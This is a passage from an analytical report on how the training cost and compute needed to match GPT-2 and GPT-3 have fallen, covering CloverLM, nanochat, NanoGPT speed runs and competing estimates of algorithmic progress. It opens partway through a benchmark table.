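| ARC-Challenge, adjusted scoring | 50.9 | – | 51.4 |
| ARC-Easy, plain scoring | 80.0 | 75.1 | – |
| ARC-Easy, adjusted scoring | 72.4 | – | 68.8 |
| HellaSwag | 71.7 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| MMLU, with examples | 41.9 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA | 61.1 | – | 76.2 |
| Natural Questions | 7.8 | – | 14.6 |

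The claim of equality is based on the four multiple-choice tests at the top: two sets of school science questions (ARC), one test of choosing the best ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and one of everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). CloverLM averages 69.6 on them, and OPT-175B averages 69.0. In the comparison with GPT-3, CloverLM averages 68.9 and GPT-3 averages 70.0. These differences are close to the tests' sampling error. The averages hide that CloverLM does better on the science questions and about seven points worse on HellaSwag.

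The scoring method affects the scores more than the difference between the models does. In plain scoring, the evaluator takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In adjusted scoring, which Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, the evaluator first divides each answer's probability by its probability without the question, so that common phrases have no advantage over rare ones. On ARC-Easy, CloverLM gets 80.0 with plain scoring and 72.4 with adjusted scoring. GPT-3's adjusted score is 68.8, so CloverLM leads by 3.6 points when both scores are adjusted, but would appear to lead by 11.2 if its plain score were used.

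OPT-175B is also a weaker standard than its size suggests, so matching it on a few tests doesn't show that a model matches GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, OPT-175B gets 31.8% and GPT-3 gets 43.9%. CloverLM comes much closer to GPT-3 on this test than OPT-175B does.

CloverLM does worst on tests where it has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. In LAMBADA, a model reads a passage and supplies its last word, and CloverLM scores 61.1 against GPT-3's 76.2. In Natural Questions, a model must answer factual questions without a source to consult, and CloverLM gets 7.8% right, about half of GPT-3's 14.6%. Brown and colleagues found that such scores rise smoothly with the number of parameters, and they suggest that larger models absorb more knowledge. If so, a model 43 times smaller than GPT-3 will have trouble matching it on Natural Questions, however good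 its training text.

OpenAI's smaller, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was also trained on 300 billion tokens. It took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, over a third less than CloverLM. It scored above 68% on LAMBADA with solved examples in the prompt, while CloverLM scored 61.1% without examples. The comparison is therefore loose, but it shows no sign of a 42-fold saving on this kind of task.

Except on MMLU, the comparison with CloverLM also leaves out the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is what drew attention to GPT-3. GPT-3's scores rise a good deal with examples, to 86.4% on LAMBADA and 29.9% on Natural Questions. CloverLM trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, half of GPT-3's limit, so it also has less room for examples.

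Test material in the training data may have raised scores on both sides of the comparison. A fault in OpenAI's filter left some in GPT-3's training text, and repeating the run was too expensive. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 57% of the LAMBADA test examples, and suggests that this may explain part of GPT-3's lead over the paper's own model. Brown and colleagues tested for this effect on LAMBADA and found it negligible. Their evidence is better because they had access to GPT-3 and could compare its scores with and without the leaked examples.

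For CloverLM, Schultheis and colleagues advise caution about strong results because the makers of ClimbMix chose its proportions by their effect on benchmark scores, and the makers of the underlying collections did not check them for test questions. Even if ClimbMix contains no test questions, text selected to raise scores on multiple-choice tests may raise those scores more than it improves the model in general. We would then expect the pattern in the table, with good results on the popular multiple-choice tests and poor ones elsewhere. But a small model with limited room for facts would produce much the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

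Comparing loss would avoid some of these problems, but GPT-3 and CloverLM have no loss figure in common. CloverLM's model card gives its loss on Wikipedia text, but Brown and colleagues left out Wikipedia-based measurements because GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia. "GPT-3 level" means something different at each step: a copy of GPT-3 for OPT-175B, a predicted loss for MosaicML, and an average over four multiple-choice tests for CloverLM.

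### A second low-budget run

The price, at least, looks credible, because another group has trained a comparable model for about as much. Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained models with about 2 billion parameters (*Puro-2B*, August 2026). Training their best model used 1.4 trillion tokens and cost $6,900. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, twice as many as CloverLM needed.

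Puro-2B was compared with Alibaba's small Qwen models, not GPT-3, so it doesn't extend the GPT-3 series. On average across 15 tests in mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, the $4,400 version beats Qwen2-1.5B, and the $6,900 version approaches Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Luo and colleagues kept the price down by using the RTX 5090, a consumer chip from Nvidia. They put its cost at $0.31 an hour, spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. Ordinary rental platforms don't offer the chip widely, because Nvidia's licence terms restrict its use in data centres. By their figures, it delivers about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a rented H200, Nvidia's data-centre chip. The same run would cost nearly $19,000 on rented H200s used equally efficiently. They also modified Nvidia's driver software, at their own risk, so that the chips could exchange data directly.

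On the RTX 5090, 8-bit arithmetic has twice the advertised peak speed of 16-bit. In their measurements, training became only 1.36 times as fast, because more than a quarter of the arithmetic stayed in 16 bits and converting between the two formats took time. After allowing for a slight loss of quality, they put the net gain at 1.34x.

Luo and colleagues state that the $6,900 excludes data preparation, failed runs, experiments and salaries. Some of those experiments relied on other people's models. To choose their training text, the researchers trained an existing Qwen model further on samples from each candidate source and kept the sources that improved it most.

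Such low costs are still unusual. Using similar accounting, Luo and colleagues estimate that training cost $719,000 for SmolLM3-3B and over $1.5 million for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, both only slightly larger models. Those models' developers were not trying to minimise the cost of reaching a modest score.

### The annual rate

CloverLM appeared in 2026. Counting 5.8 years from GPT-3 to the early part of that year, the fall in cost comes to:

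| GPT-3 baseline | CloverLM cost | Total fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million | $10,700 | 430-fold | 2.8x |
| $4.6 million | $4,600 | 1,000-fold | 3.3x |
| $12 million | $10,700 | 1,120-fold | 3.4x |
| $12 million | $4,600 | 2,600-fold | 3.9x |

Counting to the summer of 2026 instead would lower the range to between 2.7x and 3.6x.

The annual rate of decline isn't very sensitive to the price assumed for GPT-3, because any error in that price is spread over nearly six years. Using a baseline of $33 million instead of $5 million multiplies the total fall by 6.6 but the annual factor by only 1.4. The rate is similar for the period after 2022, which doesn't depend on GPT-3's price. From MosaicML's $450,000 to CloverLM, the cost fell 2.9x to 3.7x a year, although the $450,000 is a projection.

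Needing fewer FLOP accounts for about 1.9x of the annual fall in cost. With Li's baseline, the falling price of a FLOP contributes another 1.5x to 1.7x, close to the 1.49x a year that Epoch AI gives for AI chips since 2023. With the $12 million baseline, the falling price contributes 1.8x to 2.0x.

Part of the compute saving can't be repeated. Like the first DAWNBench entries, which were untuned, GPT-3 was trained inefficiently. It had too many parameters for its amount of training data, and correcting that ratio made training about three times cheaper. Excluding this one-time saving, the estimated fall in cost would be 2.4x to 3.2x a year.

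The choice of performance level matters more. If a model that also matched GPT-3 on LAMBADA and Natural Questions cost ten times as much to train as CloverLM, or roughly $50,000 to $100,000, the cost would have fallen by only 1.9x to 2.6x a year. The tenfold figure is invented, because nobody seems to have published the cheapest run that matches GPT-3 on all these tests. But a 4-billion-parameter model is probably too small to match GPT-3 on all of them, so the 2.8x to 3.9x range is best read as the rate for multiple-choice scores.

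## What made the training of a GPT-2-level model 600 times cheaper?

Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The causes are easier to separate than for GPT-3, because developers of the later GPT-2-level models have published their code, their training times and often the saving from each change. Cheaper chip time accounts for a factor of about six. Most of the rest came from training with fewer FLOP, and a smaller part from running each chip closer to its top speed.

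### From $43,000 to $73

Both prices come from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who writes free programs for training small language models. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he calculates the 2019 cost as $43,008, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. His program nanochat needed 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100s that rents for about $24 an hour. In the summary that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calls this a 600-fold fall over seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

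The 2019 figure is the weaker of the two. Karpathy's sources are a Reddit thread and a model card, and Morales (2024), in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, calls the length of the original run unknown. But the figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-2 took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Google charged $8 an hour for a device with four TPU v3 chips and a combined peak of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In 168 hours, 32 such devices could do at most 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which implies a believable utilisation of 25%. With 32 single chips, utilisation would have to be nearly 100%, so Karpathy's "chips" are almost certainly four-chip devices.

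"As good as GPT-2" here means an equal or higher score on CORE, the average score on 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge, such as the ARC science questions. Each test is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and Karpathy's January model scored 0.2585.

This comparison concerns the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI also released smaller versions, and the often-quoted price of $20 is for the smallest, with 124 million parameters, which Karpathy trained on eight Nvidia A100s (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Comparing that $20 with the $43,000 would overstate the fall in cost by 2024, at about 2,000-fold, because the largest model is twelve times the size of the smallest. Training the largest model in 2024 cost $672, for 24 hours on eight H100s at a combined $28 an hour.

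Nanochat has become cheaper since January. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists five records, to which the table adds the cost at $24 an hour:

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per weight adjustment |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | ClimbMix training text |
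| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by AI agents |

The March price is a thousandth of the 2019 price, a fall of about 2.6x a year. But these records are close to the threshold, and CORE scores vary between runs. Karpathy ran the 3 March version seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. The average beat GPT-2, but three of the seven models did not. The 9 March version beat it by a wider margin, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

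### Dividing up the fall

The cost identity (FLOP needed, divided by peak FLOP per dollar times utilisation) gives a first split of the fall in cost. GPT-2's training compute is hard to estimate because OpenAI never said how many times the model went through its training text. Epoch AI's estimate assumes about 20 passes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) assumes 10, which gives roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For the 2024 model, the table assumes 30 billion tokens, which is Gundlach's upper limit.

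| | GPT-2, 2019 | Karpathy, 2024 | nanochat, January 2026 | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 | 590x |
| FLOP needed | 0.9–2 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21x–46x |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3x |
| Utilisation | 11–25% | 40% | 50% | 2x–4.5x |

The number of machines and hours is fixed, so if training GPT-2 took more FLOP, its chips must have run closer to full speed. The two ranges therefore move in opposite directions, and the three factors multiply to about 590 either way.

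### Cheaper chips, dearer rent

The 6.3x gain in peak FLOP per dollar is based on rental prices. A TPU v3 device cost $8 an hour. Karpathy paid $3 an hour for an H100, which is more than twice as fast, at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

Purchase prices have followed a similar path over the long run. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives a rate that compounds to 6.3x over seven years. The similarity is partly coincidental, since long-run series often hold the number format fixed. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data on 32-bit performance, so it leaves out the gain from training with shorter number formats.

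Epoch AI's more recent rate, 49% a year, is faster, though its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar. Google's TPU v6e is better still, with nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar. That comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit.

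A developer who rents chips may see none of this. Rents depend on how many other people want the chips that month. H100 rents fell between late 2024 and mid-2025, but by early 2026 rents were rising:

- Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index of H100 rents that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.
- SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand chips of every type had sold out.
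- Tunguz (2026) reports that the newer B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour within six weeks that spring.
- Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

These sources track different contracts and different sets of providers, so their prices aren't comparable. But the three that extend into 2026 all show prices rising. On one-year contracts, running the same program on the same chip would have cost 38% more in March 2026 than in October 2025.

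The rental price depends even more on the provider than on the month. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand H100s at about $2 to $12 an hour. Karpathy's January run took 24.3 chip-hours, so it would cost $49 to $290 at those prices. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) gives Amazon's price for a prepaid block of time as $5.97 per H100-hour, which makes the run $145. Amazon's price may be the fairer comparison, since the $43,000 figure is based on the list price of another large cloud company. Using it would reduce the total fall in cost to about 300-fold, or 2.25x a year, and the hardware share to about 3x.

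### Number formats and software

Utilisation rose from somewhere between 11% and 25% to about 50%. Much of the work behind such gains is arranging the arithmetic so that the chip spends less time idle while data arrives from memory. Karpathy credits Flash Attention 3, which does this for attention, the part of a language model that uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one. He also credits a compiler that merges many small operations into fewer large ones.

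Shorter number formats work differently, because they raise the peak itself. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. When Karpathy moved most of nanochat's arithmetic to 8 bits, though, training time fell by only 4%. Some operations stayed in 16 bits, and each weight adjustment became slightly worse, which uses up part of the gain. (CloverLM's 4-bit training takes the same idea further.)

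Number formats also make it easy to count one saving twice. Gundlach's estimate of the hardware gain up to 2024 uses an H100 peak of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is the chip's 8-bit speed, or its 16-bit speed on networks in which half the weights are zero. Karpathy's 2024 and January 2026 runs used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is half as high. Gundlach therefore gets an 11-fold hardware gain instead of the correct 5.5-fold, which leaves too small a share of the saving for software.

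Nanochat's January run had a utilisation of 25% measured against the higher peak, or 50% against the lower one. Both figures are correct, and each gives a cost of $73 when used with its own peak. Combining the higher peak from one source with the 50% from another wrongly gives $36, a cost nobody has achieved.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how the same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose a laboratory buys chips that handle a shorter number format, and its engineers then find a way to train in that format without losing quality, which makes training 1.3 times cheaper. The engineers could fairly credit the algorithm and an outsider the hardware, but anyone who multiplies their two figures will report a gain of 1.7x when the actual gain was 1.3x.

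Byrnes gives another example, which involves no new format. A laboratory buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40%. Clever programming then restores it to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times as efficient, but only returns the price of a useful FLOP to its original level.

Epoch AI's hardware measure avoids part of the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore counts as no improvement. Any saving from shorter numbers then counts as a software gain, whereas a measure based on the highest advertised speed would count it as a hardware gain. In that case, utilisation has to be calculated against the same advertised speed.

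### What the speed runs changed

The clearest record of better training methods comes from a public contest based on the smallest GPT-2. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight H100s to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible. Karpathy's 2024 program took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants may change almost anything except the hardware and the stream of training text, so neither better chips nor better text can explain the gains.

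METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold fall. Most of the gain came early: the time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and only about twofold in the fourteen months after that. These are some of the steps from that period:

| Date | Change | Minutes | Speed-up |
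|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Rotary embeddings, tuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43x |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26x |
| October 2024 | Several small changes to the network | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47x |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09x |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, and two smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32x |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43x |
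| January 2025 | 8-bit output layer, and two smaller changes | 3.4 → 3.14 | 1.08x |

Rotary embeddings encode how far apart two words are. The extra connections carry information about the original words directly to later layers, so the layers in between don't have to pass it along. FlexAttention is a routine that restricts each token's attention to a limited stretch of earlier text and skips the rest of the calculation.

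Muon replaces Adam, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights. Adam scales the adjustment of each weight separately. Muon treats a whole table of weights together and evens out the adjustment, so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh the others. Jordan reports that a model trained with Muon needs only two-thirds as much text to learn the same amount, and that each training step takes less than 2% longer.

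The 15-fold gain came from twenty steps. The five largest steps in the table together gave a 5x gain, and the fifteen smaller ones gave the remaining 3x. By early 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the loss that Karpathy's had reached with 10 billion.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by one of the contestants, lists sixteen later changes that helped cut the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The contestant roughly estimates that changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds and pure engineering saved 9. One of the better ideas was to give each chip the openings of at least sixteen different documents at every step, so that one very long document couldn't dominate an adjustment. Another change saved 1.5 seconds by storing 56 or 72 control numbers instead of 64, though the contestant isn't sure why it works.

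Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record from its log. He finds that lower FLOP counts explain nearly all of the fall in time, while everything else contributed only about 1.1x. The 1.1x is a net figure. Three steps that mainly made better use of the chips (spreading Muon's work across them, the PyTorch update and switching part of the network to 16-bit numbers) multiply to 1.3x, but spreading Muon's work, for instance, partly recovered time that Muon had added. Gundlach points out that Karpathy's program was already well optimised in 2024, so most of the easy software savings came before the contest began.

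The measured time leaves out some costs, such as compiling the program, which took around five minutes on first use in early 2025. The training run now lasts under a minute and a half, so a customer who rented the machine just once would pay more for compiling than for training.

### Do the savings carry over to larger models?

Most of nanochat's improvements came from the speed runs, so it offers a partial test. Between Karpathy's 2024 model and his January 2026 one, the FLOP needed fell about sixfold. Both models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, so better text explains little of the drop. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag and not on CORE, and some of the reduction came from changes in model size and training length.

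Sixfold is still much less than the contest's 31-fold. An early experiment by Jordan also suggests that the gain is smaller for the larger model. He scaled up the October 2024 speed-run program to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program at the same hourly price. This was a 2.5-fold saving, while the small model already trained 3.4 times as fast. Gundlach, however, describes the gains at the two sizes as similar.

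Some tricks depend on model size. Karpathy tuned the amount of text per weight adjustment on a small model and later found that the larger one trained better with twice as much. He also reports that some techniques from the speed runs did not work in nanochat. But the AI agents behind the 9 March record made all their discoveries on a much smaller model, and the changes transferred easily. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, and METR cautions that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may differ greatly from what matters above 100 billion.

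### Better training text

OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit. The text came to about 40 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens, and OpenAI trained the model on it many times, probably for a total of about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

This threefold or fourfold saving has two causes. The text in FineWeb-Edu is better, and there is far more of it, so a developer doesn't need to repeat it. A model learns less from the tenth repetition of a page than from a new page. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gives a twofold to fourfold saving.

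Nanochat's switch to ClimbMix in March 2026 gives a more direct measurement. Training time fell by a factor of 1.37, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, although Karpathy also used a slightly smaller model. He had tried three other collections, and each had made the results worse. As with CloverLM, part of the gain may come from ClimbMix's tuning to benchmark scores, because CORE is an average of such scores.

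### Byrnes's split

In a February 2026 post, Byrnes proposed that hardware contributed 6x to the 600-fold fall in cost, better learning algorithms 5x, software optimisation 2.5x and better data 8x. He says he wrote the post quickly and is "not remotely an expert", and he didn't check the split in detail. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The other three are guesses that bring the product of the four to 600.

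It holds up rather well against the published runs:

| Cause | Byrnes's guess | Estimate from the runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6x | 6.3x | Rental prices, 2019 and 2026 |
| Software optimisation | 2.5x | 2x–4.5x | Utilisation, 2019 and 2026 |
| Learning algorithms | 5x | About 6x | Fall in FLOP, 2024–2026 |
| Training text and its use | 8x | 3.3x–7.4x | Fall in FLOP, 2019–2024 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the FLOP saved before 2024 came from the training data and the FLOP saved afterwards came from the algorithms. This is roughly right, because Karpathy's 2024 model stayed close to GPT-2's original design. If so, Byrnes gives slightly too much credit to data. His 8x figure requires GPT-2 to have been trained on more than 20 passes through its data. If the correct number is 10, data contributed less than half that much and software contributed more.

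The speed-run logs are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design that GPT-2 already used) and Chinchilla scaling. Dividing the contest's 31x by Gundlach's 1.1x leaves about 28x, all of it achieved on fixed text. Part of that must come from tuning to one small model and one loss target. For a model of GPT-2's full size, the sixfold estimate is the better guide, and it supports Byrnes's view.

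### Which savings can continue

Utilisation has the firmest limit. Nanochat's is already 50%, so it can at most double, and no real program will ever reach 100%. If utilisation had stayed at its 2019 level, the total fall in cost would have been 130-fold to 290-fold, or 2.0x to 2.25x a year instead of 2.5x. Savings from smaller number formats are also limited, since no format can use less than one bit, and going from 16 bits to 8 saved nanochat very little. Training on fresh text instead of repeating old text was also a saving that developers could make only once.

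No one can calculate a limit on how much algorithms can improve, but the speed runs show that each gain is getting harder. The record was 3.0 minutes in February 2025, after a change in the timing rules. In June 2026, according to Wang (2026), an AI system built by the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The record time therefore fell by about 1.9x a year over those sixteen months, after falling 15-fold in the first eight months of the speed runs.

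In May 2026, three Yale students described what it now takes to set a new record (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). They tried a couple of dozen ideas, many from recent research papers, and most made things worse. Several newer optimisers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which is about the length of the whole run. Their one successful change let the network remove information that attention had needlessly repeated, which saved 0.6 seconds out of 81.8.

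AI agents can search for improvements much faster than students, though it is unclear how far this will help. Prime Intellect had agents carry out about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser. The agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods, but rarely produced new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks several more orders of magnitude of improvement are possible before then, especially if contestants are allowed to make larger changes to the network's design.

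## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall, and why do estimates disagree?

Where developers have matched an old language model, the training compute needed has fallen by less than 2x a year (about 1.5x to 1.7x for GPT-2 and 1.9x for GPT-3's multiple-choice scores). Estimates from large collections of models are mostly higher, ranging from about 2x to 60x a year. Poor data explains part of this spread. The estimates also measure different things, and only some describe what it would take to train an old model again.

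### Two methods

The simpler method is to pick a performance level, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the models before it. A line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year. Suppose the first model to score 50 points on an index used 10²⁵ FLOP, another reached that score a year later with 3 × 10²⁴, and a third did so a year after that with 10²⁴. The required compute has fallen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year.

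This method doesn't require a theory of how performance depends on compute. But few models set a record at any one level, so one wrong compute figure can change the slope a lot.

The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models, with performance depending on compute and release date, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. This uses far more of the data and works even if no two models perform equally well. But the estimate may be wrong if the equation doesn't describe that relationship well.

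### The 2024 estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with the form of the Chinchilla equation for loss and let parameters and training text become more useful over time:

**loss = E + A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β**

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. Better methods make each parameter more effective at a rate g and each token more effective at a rate h. If g were 0.5, a billion parameters would be as effective as 1.65 billion were a year earlier. A developer who only wants to match the old loss can therefore divide N by e^g and D by e^h each year. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, it falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

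"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8x reduction a year, usually rounded to 3x, and it became the standard figure. With updated data, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

Other figures are similar to this estimate, but they support it less than they seem to. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares it with a 2025 figure of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another research group's estimate of 3x a year. Amodei's figure is a guess, and the 3x comes from the falling price of running models, which is a different quantity.

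### Faster estimates from benchmark scores

Developers rarely publish the loss of recent models, so newer estimates use benchmark scores instead. Most benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, so researchers have to combine many of them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts how well the model does on the benchmark. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65.

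They then related capability to training compute:

**capability = k × log(compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes, so that differences within a family come mainly from compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models not known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. This gives:

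**annual factor = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

Doubling the compute adds about 0.116 to a model's capability score (0.168 times the natural logarithm of 2). A year of better methods adds 0.297, the same gain as multiplying the compute by about six (2.6 doublings).

The trouble is that k depends on twelve models. Ho and colleagues report what happens under other choices:

| Choice | Annual factor |
|---|---|
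| Average of three Llama families | 6x |
| Llama 2 family only | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 family only | 20x |
| Distilled models included | 5x |
| k estimated from all models with known compute | 2.7x |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20x |
| Lines through the cheapest models, median | 10x |

Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family than in the other two families. The equation therefore attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods, and the estimated rate jumps to 20x. The researchers are suspicious of this result but found no good reason to exclude it.

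The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025, using capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for each level of the index. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x a year when the lines were averaged and weighted by how informative Scher judged each one to be.

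Much of the difference comes from one capability level, 45 points on the index, where the compute needed appears to fall nearly 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute, was the first model in the data to pass that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less, though training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

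In February 2026, Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate is a personal judgement that covers gains in both pre-training and post-training, and Ho admits that it might change from one day to the next.

### Why the data are so poor

Many leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so their models are either left out of the analysis or included with an outsider's estimate. If the first model to reach a level is missing, a later and perhaps less efficient one becomes the starting point, which can exaggerate the fall. The record-holder method is also biased because it selects the model with the lowest recorded compute at each date, and some of those figures will be low by mistake. Before Scher corrected a couple of wrong entries,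 the estimated fall was around 200x a year.

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the training compute for similar performance. Treating that difference as a monthly trend gives the absurd result that compute needs fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

Critics of Scher's estimate suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and another model that used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and the same median of 16x, so inefficient starting models don't explain all the high rates. But the rates cover short periods, with less than nine months between the first and last record-holders for the levels from 30 to 45 points. As with the first DAWNBench entries, the fastest improvement may come just after someone reaches a level.

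In *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) objects that the statistical models treat every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date. If small models attract attention only when their methods are unusually good, the small models in the data will look almost as capable as large ones, and the equation will underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate the effect of time. If instead the laboratories with the best methods also have the most chips, the errors will be reversed. According to Ho, a correction could make the growth rate in the 2024 study as much as nine times slower. If that refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, 3x a year would become about 1.1x.

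Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave scores 0.12 higher on average, a difference too small to rule out chance. With their value of k, that difference corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. If it is real and built up over two or three years, it would make a true rate of 4x or 5x a year look like 6x.

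Missing post-training compute is probably a bigger problem. The compute figures mostly cover pre-training, but companies have put much of their recent effort into reasoning models, which get further training on problems with checkable answers and then work through many steps before they reply. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning training improved scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. A single tenfold gain within the two and a half years of Scher's data would by itself multiply the annual rate by 2.5.

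Part of that gain reflects a shift in cost from training the model to running it, because a reasoning model uses more computation for every answer. Someone pricing only the training run would mistake this shift for a saving.

### Looking for the inventions

Compute efficiency supposedly improved 22,000-fold over the period covered by the 2024 study. It should be possible to trace a gain that large to specific inventions, and in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by experiment.

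They began with a small, modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, about a four-hundredth the size of GPT-2. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the savings were modest:

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
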